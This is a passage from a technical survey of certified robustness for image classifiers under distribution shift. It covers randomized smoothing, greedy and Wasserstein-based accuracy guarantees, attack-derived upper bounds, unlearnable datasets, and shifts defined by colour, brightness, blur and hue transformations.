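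Their main objection is that a useless classifier can have a large average certified radius. If a classifier always returns the same label, its radii are zero on every other class, but its radii on that class grow without limit as the number of noisy copies increases, and so does its average. In their example, the data have two equally common classes, σ is 1 and the certificate uses 200 noisy copies. The constant classifier's average is 0.913, slightly above the 0.909 of a classifier whose noisy predictions are right 90% of the time on every input. The greedy bound separates the two clearly at ε = 0.1, where the constant classifier keeps a guarantee of 44.5% and the limit above allows the other a guarantee of up to 89%.

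The average also rises when radii grow on inputs the adversary would never attack. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius by about 0.76, which adds as much to the average as raising another input's radius from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods they tested did worse than plain Gaussian training on hard inputs and better on easy ones. They then reproduced most of the published progress, and set a new best average on CIFAR-10, by deliberately neglecting hard inputs. Their method drops images with low p partway through training, shows the model images with large radii more often, and searches for noise that still causes errors on easy images.

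### Published curves, one classifier at a time

The same paper lists certified accuracy at intervals of 0.25 for each classifier separately, which is enough to estimate the order-1 greedy bound. The estimates in the table below use straight lines between the published points. For the σ = 0.5 classifier with Gaussian training, the area under these lines up to radius 1.75 is 0.558. The published average certified radius is 0.562, and the area beyond 1.75 is at most 0.0075, so the lines fit well.

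Straight lines between the published points don't give a guarantee, because the true curve could drop just after each published radius. The last column therefore gives a guarantee that holds for any curve through the points. Because the whole area under the curve equals the average certified radius, subtracting the largest possible area to the right of R gives a minimum for the area up to R. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, R = 0.75 and a shift of 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 38.3% with the staircase method to 42.7%. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, before any allowance for sampling error. "Easy-input" is the training method that neglects hard inputs, and CAT-RS is an earlier method that treats easy and hard inputs differently.

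| Training | σ | Share with a certificate | Average radius | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1, for any curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 81.3% | 0.486 | 56.9% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 42.7% |
| Easy-input | 0.25 | 76.6% | 0.564 | 58.5% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.562 | 47.5% | 38.5% | 25.9% | 33.2% |
| CAT-RS | 0.5 | 62.3% | 0.757 | 47.1% | 40.7% | 31.6% | 38.0% |
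| Easy-input | 0.5 | 59.3% | 0.760 | 45.5% | 39.5% | 31.1% | 37.3% |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 51.5% | 0.534 | 34.2% | 27.2% | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| Easy-input | 1.0 | 42.0% | 0.844 | 31.6% | 27.3% | 21.2% | 25.8% |

The classifier with the lowest average radius, 0.486, has a much better guarantee at all three shifts than the one with the highest, 0.844. The average is most misleading in comparisons between noise levels. At σ = 1, the average rises by 58% from Gaussian to easy-input training, but the guarantee at ε = 0.1 barely changes. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has a slightly lower average but a better guarantee in every column.

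At σ = 0.25, though, the methods that Sun and colleagues criticise do help. Easy-input training starts nearly five points behind Gaussian training and overtakes it at a shift of about 0.025. Beyond that, the adversary has already attacked the inputs with the smallest radii and must move on to those with medium radii, which easy-input training enlarges. If only average accuracy matters, then, whether neglecting hard inputs is a fault depends on ε. A user who cares about each class or each person has a stronger reason to object, and Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that never learns certain faces.

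They recommend replacing the average with the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This suits someone who fixes a radius before choosing a model, but the resulting curve doesn't describe any single classifier. Taking the best entry at each radius from the three easy-input rows would suggest a guarantee of about 24% at ε = 0.4, while the best single classifier of the three reaches about 19%. They also propose publishing the full distribution of p for each model, which would provide exactly the data needed for the greedy bound.

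The ImageNet results list radii only at intervals of 0.5, but the average radius can still give a guarantee. A classifier with σ = 0.25, trained on attacked noisy images, is certified on 65.3% of the images and has an average radius of 0.532. No radius can exceed 0.953 at this noise level, so the classifier's accuracy under an order-1 shift of 0.1 is at least (0.532 − 0.1)/0.953, or 45.3%.

### What attacks leave to certify

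Attack results give an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier can certify. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues attacked, which has an accuracy of 84.59%, the bound is 12.89% at an order-1 shift of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The same result also limits the guarantee at smaller shifts. An adversary can attack each image with probability 1/2, which halves both the order-1 shift and the loss of accuracy. So no certificate for this network can guarantee more than 48.7% accuracy at an order-1 shift of 4/255.

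Le and colleagues designed a search for nearby errors. The accuracies that remain after this search, averaged over many networks, follow a similar pattern.

| Test images | Networks | ε (ℓ∞) | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 9.08% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 17.71% | 8.84% |

One of the ten CIFAR-10 networks has no defence and falls to 0%. Excluding that network, the averages are 32.8% and 20.0%. Earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues gave a higher average, 45.46% at order 2 and 8/255, but they used different networks and a weaker attack.

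These results can be used to check the square-root law. The loss at order infinity is f₀ε, so the per-image attack gives the value needed to predict the losses at orders 1 and 2. For the ResNet-18, the order-infinity loss is 29.05 points. The predicted order-1 loss is √(2 × 0.2905), or 76.2 points, which would leave 8.4% accuracy. The next table gives the same prediction for three larger networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Two of them share an architecture but come from different teams.

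| Network | No shift | Order infinity | Order 2, predicted | Order 2, attacked | Order 1, predicted | Order 1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 21.3% | 25.19% | 8.4% | 12.89% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 44.6% | 42.57% | 30.7% | 28.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (a) | 92.44% | 67.46% | 35.2% | 34.73% | 21.8% | 21.74% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (b) | 93.69% | 65.84% | 32.2% | 40.76% | 19.1% | 27.69% |

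The first three predictions are surprisingly close, given that the law is an approximation for small shifts and these shifts destroy most of the accuracy. This suggests that the distances to misclassification are spread fairly evenly up to the cut-off, which is about 21/255 for the ResNet-18 and 25/255 for the WideResNet-94-16. The fourth prediction is more than 8 points too low. The network's distances may thin out above 8/255, or the search may have missed nearby errors. The second explanation has some support, because the same search left the network with 72.13% accuracy at order infinity, where another attack lowered it to 65.84%.

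If the density is the same close to zero, the law also implies that a smaller order-1 shift of 1/255 lowers the ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy to about 58%, although no image would need to move more than about 7/255. A per-image limit of 1/255 would lower accuracy by less than 4 points. Verifiers can therefore explain little of the collapse at order 1, since these figures were calculated without one.

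Bai and colleagues attacked leading networks in the ℓ2 norm with ε = 0.5. Accuracy averaged 75.78% under a per-image attack and 61.69% under an order-2 attack. For the same ε, the published radii of the easy-input classifier with σ = 0.5 guarantee at least 49.6% accuracy at order infinity and 25.7% at order 2. The 36-point gap at order 2 has several causes, including that the smoothed classifier is a different model with lower accuracy to begin with. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the verifier would require attack distances and certified radii for the same network and images.

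### Is an average budget too generous?

One objection to these low figures is that no real drift behaves like an order-1 adversary, since a limit on the average movement barely restricts individual movements. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the amount of probability an order-1 shift can move over a distance Δ falls only in proportion to ε/Δ, so a shift of 0.01 can move 1% of the data a distance of 1, or 0.1% a distance of 10. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) proves that, under an order-s limit, the worst-case probability of exceeding a large value x decays only like x^(−s), however quickly it decays in the original distribution, so the worst-case tail is very heavy at order 1.

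This form of the objection is weaker for accuracy than it seems. A wrong answer counts the same whether the input is just across the decision boundary or far beyond it, so the adversary gains nothing by moving an input further once it has crossed. In the greedy allocation, no input moves further than the cut-off R. Heavy tails matter for losses that keep growing with distance, such as a financial loss.

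A higher order shrinks the loss, as the square-root law's table shows, but only if the shift is equally small when measured at that order. For example, if fog changes 1% of the images by 25 brightness steps each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average change is 0.25 steps, but the root mean square is 2.5 steps, ten times larger. If f₀ε is 0.01 at order 1, it is then 0.1 at order 2, which makes the order-2 loss 31 points, compared with 14 at order 1. Order 2 gives the better guarantee when most images change by similar amounts, and order 1 when a few images change a lot.

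The other remedy is a cap M on how far any input may move, in addition to the limit ε on the average. An input with a certified radius above M then cannot fail. The adversary still takes the smallest radii first, but now stops at M if the budget lasts that long. The capped guarantee is therefore

$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\max\big\{\text{greedy bound at }\varepsilon,\;\Pr(r>M)\big\}$$

The second term is ordinary certified accuracy at radius M. For the ten inputs with ε = 0.05, the greedy cut-off is 0.3, so a cap of 0.3 or more leaves the guarantee at 63.3%. A cap of 0.2 raises it to 70%, and a cap of 0.1 raises it to 80%. A cap of 0.05, equal to the average, raises it to 90%, which is the order-infinity value.

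A cap helps only if it is below the cut-off, which is √(2ε/f₀) under the square-root law. For the ResNet-18 at an average of 8/255, the cap must be below 21/255. If no image could move more than 16/255, twice the average, the network's worst-case accuracy under the law would be 26.5% instead of 8.4%, still far below the 55.54% under the per-image attack.

The same reasoning applies when several such limits hold at once. Choosing the inputs with the smallest radii makes a given share of the data fail with the least movement, under any measure of movement that increases with distance. A user who knows limits on the average movement, the root mean square movement, the longest movement and the share of images affected can therefore compute a guarantee from each limit, and the best of these is the strongest guarantee that follows from the radii alone.

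None of these limits restricts which images the adversary moves or in what direction. A higher order or a cap shortens the movements, but the adversary still picks the images nearest the decision boundary and moves each one straight towards its nearest error, and there is no reason to expect fog to do this.

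## Randomizing the input to bound average accuracy directly

A tiny change to an input near the decision boundary can flip a majority-vote classifier's answer from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues avoid this jump by dropping the vote. Their classifier adds noise to the input once and returns the base classifier f's label for the noisy copy. No input has a certified radius, because the classifier's answers are random. But its average accuracy changes only gradually as the data distribution shifts, and a theorem bounds the change.

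### The theorem and its proof

Let N_x be the distribution of noisy copies of an input x, and let p(x, y) be the probability that f returns the correct label y on a copy drawn from N_x. The accuracy of the single-sample classifier under P is the average of p(x, y), written E_P[p].

The theorem uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let ψ be a concave, non-decreasing function that bounds the total variation between the noise around two inputs by their distance:

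$$\mathrm{TV}(N_x,N_{x'})\;\le\;\psi(\|x-x'\|)$$

Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues is that every Q within order-1 Wasserstein distance ε of P satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[p]\,\big|\;\le\;\psi(\varepsilon)$$

The proof starts with a transport plan π that turns P into Q with an average movement of at most ε. Since the plan can't change labels, it pairs each example (x, y) with some (x′, y), and the accuracy on P minus the accuracy on Q is the average of p(x, y) − p(x′, y) over these pairs.

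For a pair x and x′, p(x, y) and p(x′, y) are the probabilities that N_x and N_x′ assign to the same set, the images that f labels y. They differ by at most the total variation distance between N_x and N_x′, which is at most ψ(‖x − x′‖). This bound holds for any f.

Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[p]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\psi(\|x-x'\|)\big]\;\le\;\psi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x-x'\|\big)\;\le\;\psi(\varepsilon)$$

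The middle step follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The last step holds because ψ never decreases.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the two clouds of noise differ most on one side of the plane halfway between their centres, which gives

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)=\operatorname{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

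in the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5, a shift of size 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points. For small shifts the cost is close to 0.4 ε/σ. Other noise gives other functions. If the noise is uniform over an interval of width b for each pixel value, then ψ(ε) = min(ε/b, 1), with distance measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Kumar and colleagues also apply the theorem to colour and hue changes, with noise in the parameters of the change instead of in the pixels.

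The theorem covers any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between the region of an image that a model marks and the correct region. It also holds at every order, because order 1 sets the loosest limit on the shift.

### Certifying a model in 25 seconds

To certify a model, Kumar and colleagues draw an example, make one noisy copy and check whether f labels it correctly. They repeat this 100,000 times and compute a lower confidence limit on the true share of correct answers with the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact interval for proportions. They then subtract ψ(ε). At 99.9% confidence this takes about 25 seconds per model, compared with 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for certified radii. One run covers every ε, because only ψ(ε) changes. The single-sample classifier also needs only one evaluation of the network per prediction.

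CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 samples from the test set would include several noisy copies of each image, and copies of the same image aren't independent draws from P. At 80% accuracy, the confidence interval subtracts about 0.4 percentage points for 100,000 independent samples and about 1.2 for one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 images. The difference is small compared with ψ(ε), but subtracting 1.2 points is safer because the guarantee concerns the whole distribution.

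### One noisy copy against a majority vote

Suppose σ = 0.5, and f correctly classifies 99% of noisy copies for half the inputs and 55% for the other half. An exact majority vote classifies every input correctly. The usual smoothing formula gives certified radii of 1.163 for the first half and 0.063 for the second. The single-sample classifier is right 77% of the time. The table gives the order-1 guarantees.

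| Shift ε | Majority vote, greedy bound | Single sample, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 76.2% |
| 0.05 | 48.4% | 73.0% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 38.7% |

The two guarantees cross near ε = 0.015. Moving the whole fragile half by 0.063 takes a budget of only 0.031, so by ε = 0.05 the majority vote has lost all its accuracy on that half. The same movement barely affects the single-sample classifier, because f still gets about 50% of each input's noisy copies right, down from 55%.

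This explains why the loss is linear in ε for small shifts. Under a majority vote, small movements can flip the predictions on inputs near the boundary, which leads to the square-root law. When accuracy on an input is a probability, each unit of movement lowers it by at most about 0.4/σ, wherever the adversary applies it. The square-root law gave a loss of 10.8 points at ε = 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 from the previous section. Theorem 1 gives a loss of 1.6 points for its single-sample counterpart.

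Randomizing the input usually gives lower accuracy on unshifted data than taking the majority vote. An input on which f is right 55% of the time under noise counts as 0.55 instead of 1. The randomized classifier gains some accuracy on inputs that the vote gets wrong, but for a good classifier this rarely makes up the difference. Its answers are also random, so the same photograph can get different labels on different occasions, and the guarantee covers the average over inputs and noise, not any particular prediction. Repeating the query and taking the most common answer would bring back the majority vote and its weaknesses. If an attacker can resubmit an image until the classifier errs, high average accuracy offers little protection.

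### The same comparison on real networks

Published radii are enough to run this comparison on real classifiers, with a step derived here. A certified radius r from randomized smoothing means that f is right on at least Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies. As r grows from 0 to its largest possible value of 3.81σ, Φ(r/σ) rises from 1/2 to almost 1 along a concave curve, so it stays above the straight line between those endpoints. If s is the share of inputs with a certificate and a is the average certified radius, averaging over the inputs gives

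$$\mathbb{E}_P[p]\;\ge\;\frac{s}{2}+\frac{a}{7.62\,\sigma}$$

The next table applies this to the three CIFAR-10 classifiers with plain Gaussian training that Sun and colleagues certified. The majority-vote rows repeat the estimates from the previous section, and the single-sample rows are lower bounds. No figure accounts for sampling error.

| σ | Classifier | No shift | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
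|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | majority vote | 81.3% | 56.9% | 46.4% | 31.2% |
| 0.25 | single sample | 66.2% | 58.2% | 50.3% | 35.1% |
| 0.5 | majority vote | 68.7% | 47.5% | 38.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.5 | single sample | 49.1% | 45.1% | 41.1% | 33.2% |
| 1.0 | majority vote | 51.5% | 34.2% | 27.2% | 17.7% |
| 1.0 | single sample | 32.8% | 30.8% | 28.8% | 24.8% |

At shifts of 0.1 and 0.2, the single-sample classifier has the better guarantee at all three noise levels, even though its figures come from a crude lower bound on its accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the published certified accuracy of 66.7% at radius 0.25 allows a tighter bound, with a separate line on each side of that radius. This raises the lower bound on accuracy without shift to 70.6%, and the guarantees to 62.6%, 54.8% and 39.5%. If an order-1 shift of this size is expected, dropping the vote improves the guarantee by 6 to 8 points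 here, but it can lower accuracy by up to 11 points if no shift occurs.

### Using the noisy accuracy of each input

Theorem 1 uses only the average of p(x, y), and its bound assumes that every input loses accuracy at the worst possible rate, though many can't lose it that fast. By the argument behind the smoothing radius, an input with noisy accuracy p still has noisy accuracy of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ) after moving a distance δ.

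*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general property behind this, that the worst case over a ball of altered inputs depends on the classifier only through p.

The loss, p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), is the probability that a standard normal variable falls in an interval of length δ/σ ending at Φ⁻¹(p). This probability is largest when the interval is centred at zero, and it then equals ψ(δ), so no input can lose more than ψ(δ). An input with p near 1 loses much less while δ is small, because its interval lies in the tail, where the density is low.

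The adversary's best use of the budget is now a version of the knapsack problem in which each input fails gradually. The duality argument behind the greedy bound carries over. For any λ ≥ 0, add λ times the movement to each input's remaining accuracy, minimise over the movement, and subtract λε at the end. The bound derived this way is

$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\min_{\delta\ge0}\Big(\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tfrac{\delta}{\sigma}\big)+\lambda\delta\Big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}$$

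It is never weaker than Theorem 1, because each input's loss is at most ψ(δ).

The gain from the refinement depends on how the values of p are spread. In the two-group example with ε = 0.05, the gain is almost zero because the adversary uses the whole budget on inputs with p = 0.55, which lose accuracy at nearly the maximum rate. At ε = 0.5, the adversary has to use part of the budget on the inputs with p = 0.99, and the refinement raises the guarantee from 38.7% to 46.5%.

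If f is right on 99% of noisy copies of every input, the refined bound is already better at ε = 0.1. It guarantees 94.0% accuracy, compared with 91.0% from Theorem 1 and 91.4% from the greedy bound on the majority vote. Small movements barely reduce accuracy here, so the adversary does best by moving about 6% of the data a distance of 1.65 and leaving the rest in place.

The refinement loses the method's main practical advantage because it needs p for each image separately, whereas one noisy copy per image is enough to estimate the average of p. With 100,000 copies for each of 10,000 images, the computation again takes the 42 hours that certified radii require. Using fewer copies loosens the estimates. If 990 of 1,000 copies are right, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p is only 97.6%. Using that limit for every input lowers the 94.0% guarantee to 92.1%, which is barely better than Theorem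 1. The quantity inside the expectation rises with p and lies between 0 and 1, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction from the section on sampling error applies, plus the chance α that an image's limit is wrong.

### Attacks with an average budget

Kumar and colleagues tested Theorem 1 against attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-10 they used the 110-layer networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. For SVHN they trained 20-layer networks in the same way. They tested each network with noise of the same strength as in its training.

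The baseline was an ordinary network without noise, attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The attacker left an image alone if the change needed was above a threshold, and varying that threshold produced a curve of accuracy against average movement. The single-sample classifier's certified accuracy was far above the ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

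That gap shows that the certificate isn't vacuous, but the baseline is easy to beat because ordinary networks fail after very small changes. The comparison with a majority vote over the same base classifier is more informative, and there the advantage is several points.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the single-sample classifiers themselves. This is harder to do well, because a larger change to an image only raises the chance of an error and never makes one certain. They ran an attack at 16 sizes, from 1/8 to 2, and estimated the error rate at each size from 100 noisy copies. For each image they then chose the largest size at which the increase in error rate, divided by the size, exceeded a threshold γ, or left the image unchanged if no size qualified. They measured the final accuracy on 100 fresh noisy copies, so that the noise used to choose the attack couldn't make it look stronger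 than it was.

The experiments used two versions of the loss that the attack increases, and the choice made very little difference. One version averages the network's outputs over the noise before computing the loss, as in earlier attacks on majority votes. The other averages the loss itself, which fits a classifier that answers from one noisy copy of the input.

The attack's rule for choosing the size of a change could be stronger. It accepts a large change as long as the average increase in error per unit of movement is above γ, even if the last part of the movement adds almost no error. Choosing the size that maximises the increase in error minus γ times the size would raise the error at least as much for the same total movement. The accuracies under this attack may therefore overstate how robust the classifiers are, and part of the gap between these accuracies and the certificate may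 come from the attack's weakness.

### Datasets made to be unlearnable

The theorem bounds changes in accuracy in both directions, and Kumar and colleagues also use this to study "unlearnable" datasets. These contain images that someone has altered slightly so that models trained on them fail on ordinary images. The aim can be to protect privacy, for example by stopping a company from training on personal photographs. A model trained on such data looks fine to its owner because it scores well on held-out images from the same altered collection.

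Let P be the distribution of clean images and Q the distribution of altered ones. If no alteration is longer than ε in the ℓ2 norm, the Wasserstein distance between them is at most ε. The owner can measure the accuracy of a single-sample classifier on held-out altered images, and Theorem 1 then guarantees that

$$\text{accuracy on clean images}\;\ge\;\text{accuracy on altered images}-\psi(\varepsilon)$$

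To test this, Kumar and colleagues adapted a method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021. The original method alters the whole dataset while training a stand-in model on it, so every alteration depends on all the images. The held-out images would then no longer be independent samples, which the statistics require. Kumar's group therefore trained the stand-in model on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then discarded those images. With that model fixed, they altered 20,000 training images and 10,000 validation images one by one, and kept the 10,000 original test images clean. They compare this to a camera that alters each photograph as it takes it, using a model installed at the factory.

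The experiments used two attackers, one that ignored the noise and one that accounted for it by optimizing each alteration against an average over eight noisy copies. Each experiment was repeated five times.

The attack still worked on an ordinary network, which had high accuracy on the altered validation images and low accuracy on the clean test images. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, tests the single-sample classifier with σ = 0.4 against the attacker that included the noise. The classifier's accuracies on altered and clean images were similar even when the alterations were large, but its overall accuracy was substantially lower.

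The certificate is much weaker than this observed agreement. With σ = 0.4, it subtracts 9.9 points for ε = 0.1, 46.8 points for ε = 0.5 and 78.9 points for ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, a classifier with 60% accuracy on altered images is guaranteed only 13% on clean ones, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

Kumar and colleagues call this a hardness result for creating unlearnable datasets. It rules out a hidden failure, in which the model does well on altered data and badly on clean data. Someone who wants to make the data useless can still try to lower both accuracies, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the accuracy on altered images. The owner also has to know ε, which is difficult without clean copies of the images for comparison.

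### Related bounds on expected loss

In an earlier attempt to combine smoothing with Wasserstein shifts, *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) bound the average training loss on noisy inputs, which has no fixed relation to accuracy. They use squared ℓ2 distance as the transport cost and a dual bound of the same type as the one behind the greedy bound. They train a network to minimise their bound by adding noise to attacked images.

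They also prove that noise lowers the worst-case loss, but this result follows from how they count the noise. Their definition requires the shifted data to stay within the Wasserstein limit after the noise is added. The noisy distributions are then a subset of those available to an adversary facing the classifier without noise, so the worst case among them can't be higher. This result therefore doesn't show that the noise makes the classifier more robust. Theorem 1 applies the limit to the shift alone, which is what a user needs, since the classifier adds the noise itself.

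The accounting also makes their reported shift sizes hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, the noise alone adds about 30.7 to the average squared distance, equivalent to a movement of 5.5. The sizes they list for CIFAR-10 range from 0.28 to 1.53, so they seem to exclude the noise. Their strongest evidence comes from attacks. With changes of up to 0.92 per image, their network kept 66.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.43% for the best other method.

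Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, generalizes the step from single inputs to averages. The growth rate of a loss is the most it can increase when an input moves by at most t. Chu takes the largest growth rate over all the data points and then the lowest concave curve that lies above it. For an order-1 shift of size ε, the average loss can rise by at most the height of that curve at ε. The proof uses Jensen's inequality in the same way as Theorem 1, and the loss doesn't have to be continuous.

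For the single-sample classifier, the loss on an input is 1 − p(x, y), and its growth rate is at most ψ(t). Since ψ is concave, Chu's bound gives Theorem 1 for any finite dataset. Chu's formula for a layer of sigmoid units has the same form as the Gaussian ψ. Each is the value of an S-shaped curve at t/2 minus its value at −t/2.

The result is much weaker for a classifier without noise. Suppose the radii in the ten-input example are true distances and ε = 0.05. The loss of the input at distance 0.1 jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.1, and the lowest concave curve above that jump is a straight line from 0 that reaches 1 at the same point. The bound then allows accuracy to fall by 50 points and guarantees 40%, while the greedy bound gives the exact worst case of 63.3%. Chu's curve takes the maximum over data points, so one fragile input determines its slope for the whole dataset, whereas the greedy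 bound uses each radius separately.

Chu also proves an upper bound on worst-case accuracy by having the adversary move every input by the same average distance ε. An input at distance m > ε then fails with probability ε/m. For the ten inputs, this lowers accuracy to 76.2%, so the two results together show that worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 76.2%.

For networks without noise, Chu bounds the growth rate layer by layer. Linear and ReLU layers contribute only their Lipschitz constants, so a ReLU network gains little until its output passes through a function that levels off, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. On a small network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid, the certificate was much tighter than the usual Lipschitz bound. It was also steadier during training than a gradient-based estimate, which isn't a true upper bound.

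## Shifts made of rotations, colour changes and other transformations

Halving the green channel of a CIFAR-10 image gives it a purple tint but leaves the object easy to recognise. If the green values are typically around half of full brightness, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 8. The largest ℓ2 radius that randomized smoothing can certify at σ = 1 with 100,000 noisy copies is 3.8, so none of the guarantees from the earlier sections cover an average change of this size. But the same transformation can be described by one small number, a green gain of one half. Kumar and colleagues obtain guarantees for such visible changes by measuring their size in the transformation's parameters instead of in pixels.

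### Distance measured in parameters

Let T(x, θ) be the image that results from applying a transformation with parameters θ to x, with T(x, 0) = x. The transformation distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter change that turns the first into the second:

$$d_T(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}\min\{\|\theta\| : T(x_1,\theta)=x_2\} & \text{if some such } \theta \text{ exists}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

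This distance replaces the pixel norm in the transport cost, and labels stay fixed as before. A Wasserstein shift of size ε then changes the parameters by at most ε on average, however far the pixels move.

The single-sample classifier now draws a random parameter δ and returns the base classifier's label for T(x, δ). To use Theorem 1, we need a function ψ for these random images. This is where the proof needs additive composability, the property that applying θ₁ and then θ₂ equals applying θ₁ + θ₂ once:

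$$T(T(x,\theta_1),\theta_2)=T(x,\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

Suppose x₂ = T(x₁, θ). The random images around x₁ are T(x₁, δ), and by composability those around x₂ are T(T(x₁, θ), δ) = T(x₁, θ + δ). Applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so the distance between the two sets of random images is at most the distance between the distributions of δ and θ + δ. For Gaussian δ, that distance is ψ(‖θ‖), and the rest of the proof of Theorem 1 is unchanged. Without composability, the random images around x₂ need not have the form T(x₁, ·), so the proof fails at its first step.

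### Colour, brightness and blur

For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. Before rescaling, a parameter of 1 doubles a channel and −1 halves it. The transformation is composable because applying two shifts in a row adds their exponents, and the final rescaling removes the effect of the earlier one.

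Because of the rescaling, adding the same number to all three parameters changes nothing. Halving green alone, θ = (0, −1, 0), has the same effect as θ = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), so its transformation distance is 0.82 instead of 1.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the three parameters, ψ is the same as for Gaussian pixel noise. At σ = 0.8, a shift of 0.5 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 25 percentage points. A random colour change of that average size multiplies or divides each channel by roughly 1.24. When Kumar and colleagues compare their certificate with an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they train with σ = 0.8 but add noise with σ = 10 at test time, which reduces the drop for the same shift to 2 points.

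With noise that strong, one colour channel gains at least a factor of eight relative to each of the others in about three quarters of draws, so the classifier mostly sees a single channel. It can still do well because objects remain recognisable in one channel.

For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues raise every pixel's value by a multiple of the image's average and then rescale. They draw the two parameters uniformly between 0 and a, so the ψ for uniform noise, min(ε/a, 1), applies. With a = 12, the value in their comparison, a shift of size 1 lowers the accuracy guarantee by 8.3 percentage points.

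The proof of composability covers only non-negative parameters. A negative parameter could push dark pixels below zero, and clipping them would destroy information that a later change cannot restore. Total variation is symmetric, however, so the theorem also covers a collection of darker images if brightening them would recover the originals.

The certified accuracy was often higher than the undefended network's measured accuracy under the same average shift. This comparison favours the undefended network, because Kumar and colleagues tested it only on random parameter changes, and a deliberate attack could lower its accuracy further. They repeated the colour and brightness experiments on SVHN and found similar trends, which they report only as curves.

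Gaussian blur also fits the theorem. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows that blurring twice equals blurring once with the sum of the two squared kernel radii, and that the parameters are always positive. If the noise is also positive and its density never increases, ψ(ε) is the probability of drawing a value below ε (derived here). For a small shift, this is about ε/s with exponential noise but only 0.29 ε/s with uniform noise of the same standard deviation s. *TSS* recommends exponential noise for blur because it gives majority votes the largest certified radii, so the better noise depends on whether the user wants large radii or a small loss of accuracy under shift.

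### Noise that covers every possible shift

The hue of a pixel is an angle on the colour wheel, and a hue shift rotates every pixel's angle by the same amount. Kumar and colleagues rotate the hue by a uniformly random angle from the whole circle. A fixed rotation followed by a uniformly random one is again uniformly random, so the random images around x₁ and its hue-shifted version x₂ have the same distribution. ψ is therefore zero at every finite distance, and the guarantee does not depend on ε. On CIFAR-10, the best of several networks, which was trained on hues from the whole circle, has a certified accuracy of 87.9% under hue shifts of any size.

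The same approach works for colour shifts. Kumar and colleagues pick one of the three channels at random, scale its maximum to 1 and set the other two to zero. Changing the channel gains does not affect the resulting image, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Gaussian noise on the gains approaches this scheme as σ grows.

A classifier with a flat guarantee cannot use any information that the noise erases. Hue matters little for telling a horse from a truck, but a classifier of traffic lights or ripe fruit would lose the feature it needs most.

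Invariance also removes the reason to classify from a single noisy copy instead of a majority vote. If the random images around x and around its shifted version have the same distribution, an exact majority vote gives both the same answer. Every image the vote classifies correctly then has an infinite certified radius in transformation distance, so no shift budget is large enough to make the vote misclassify it.

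A network can be made exactly invariant to colour shifts without adding noise. Dividing each channel by its own maximum gives the same image whatever the gains were, as long as no channel is entirely zero. A network trained on such images would keep its ordinary accuracy under any colour shift, and it would use all three channels instead of one. The invariance follows from the definition of the shift, but the network's accuracy would have to be measured.

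### Why rotation breaks the proof

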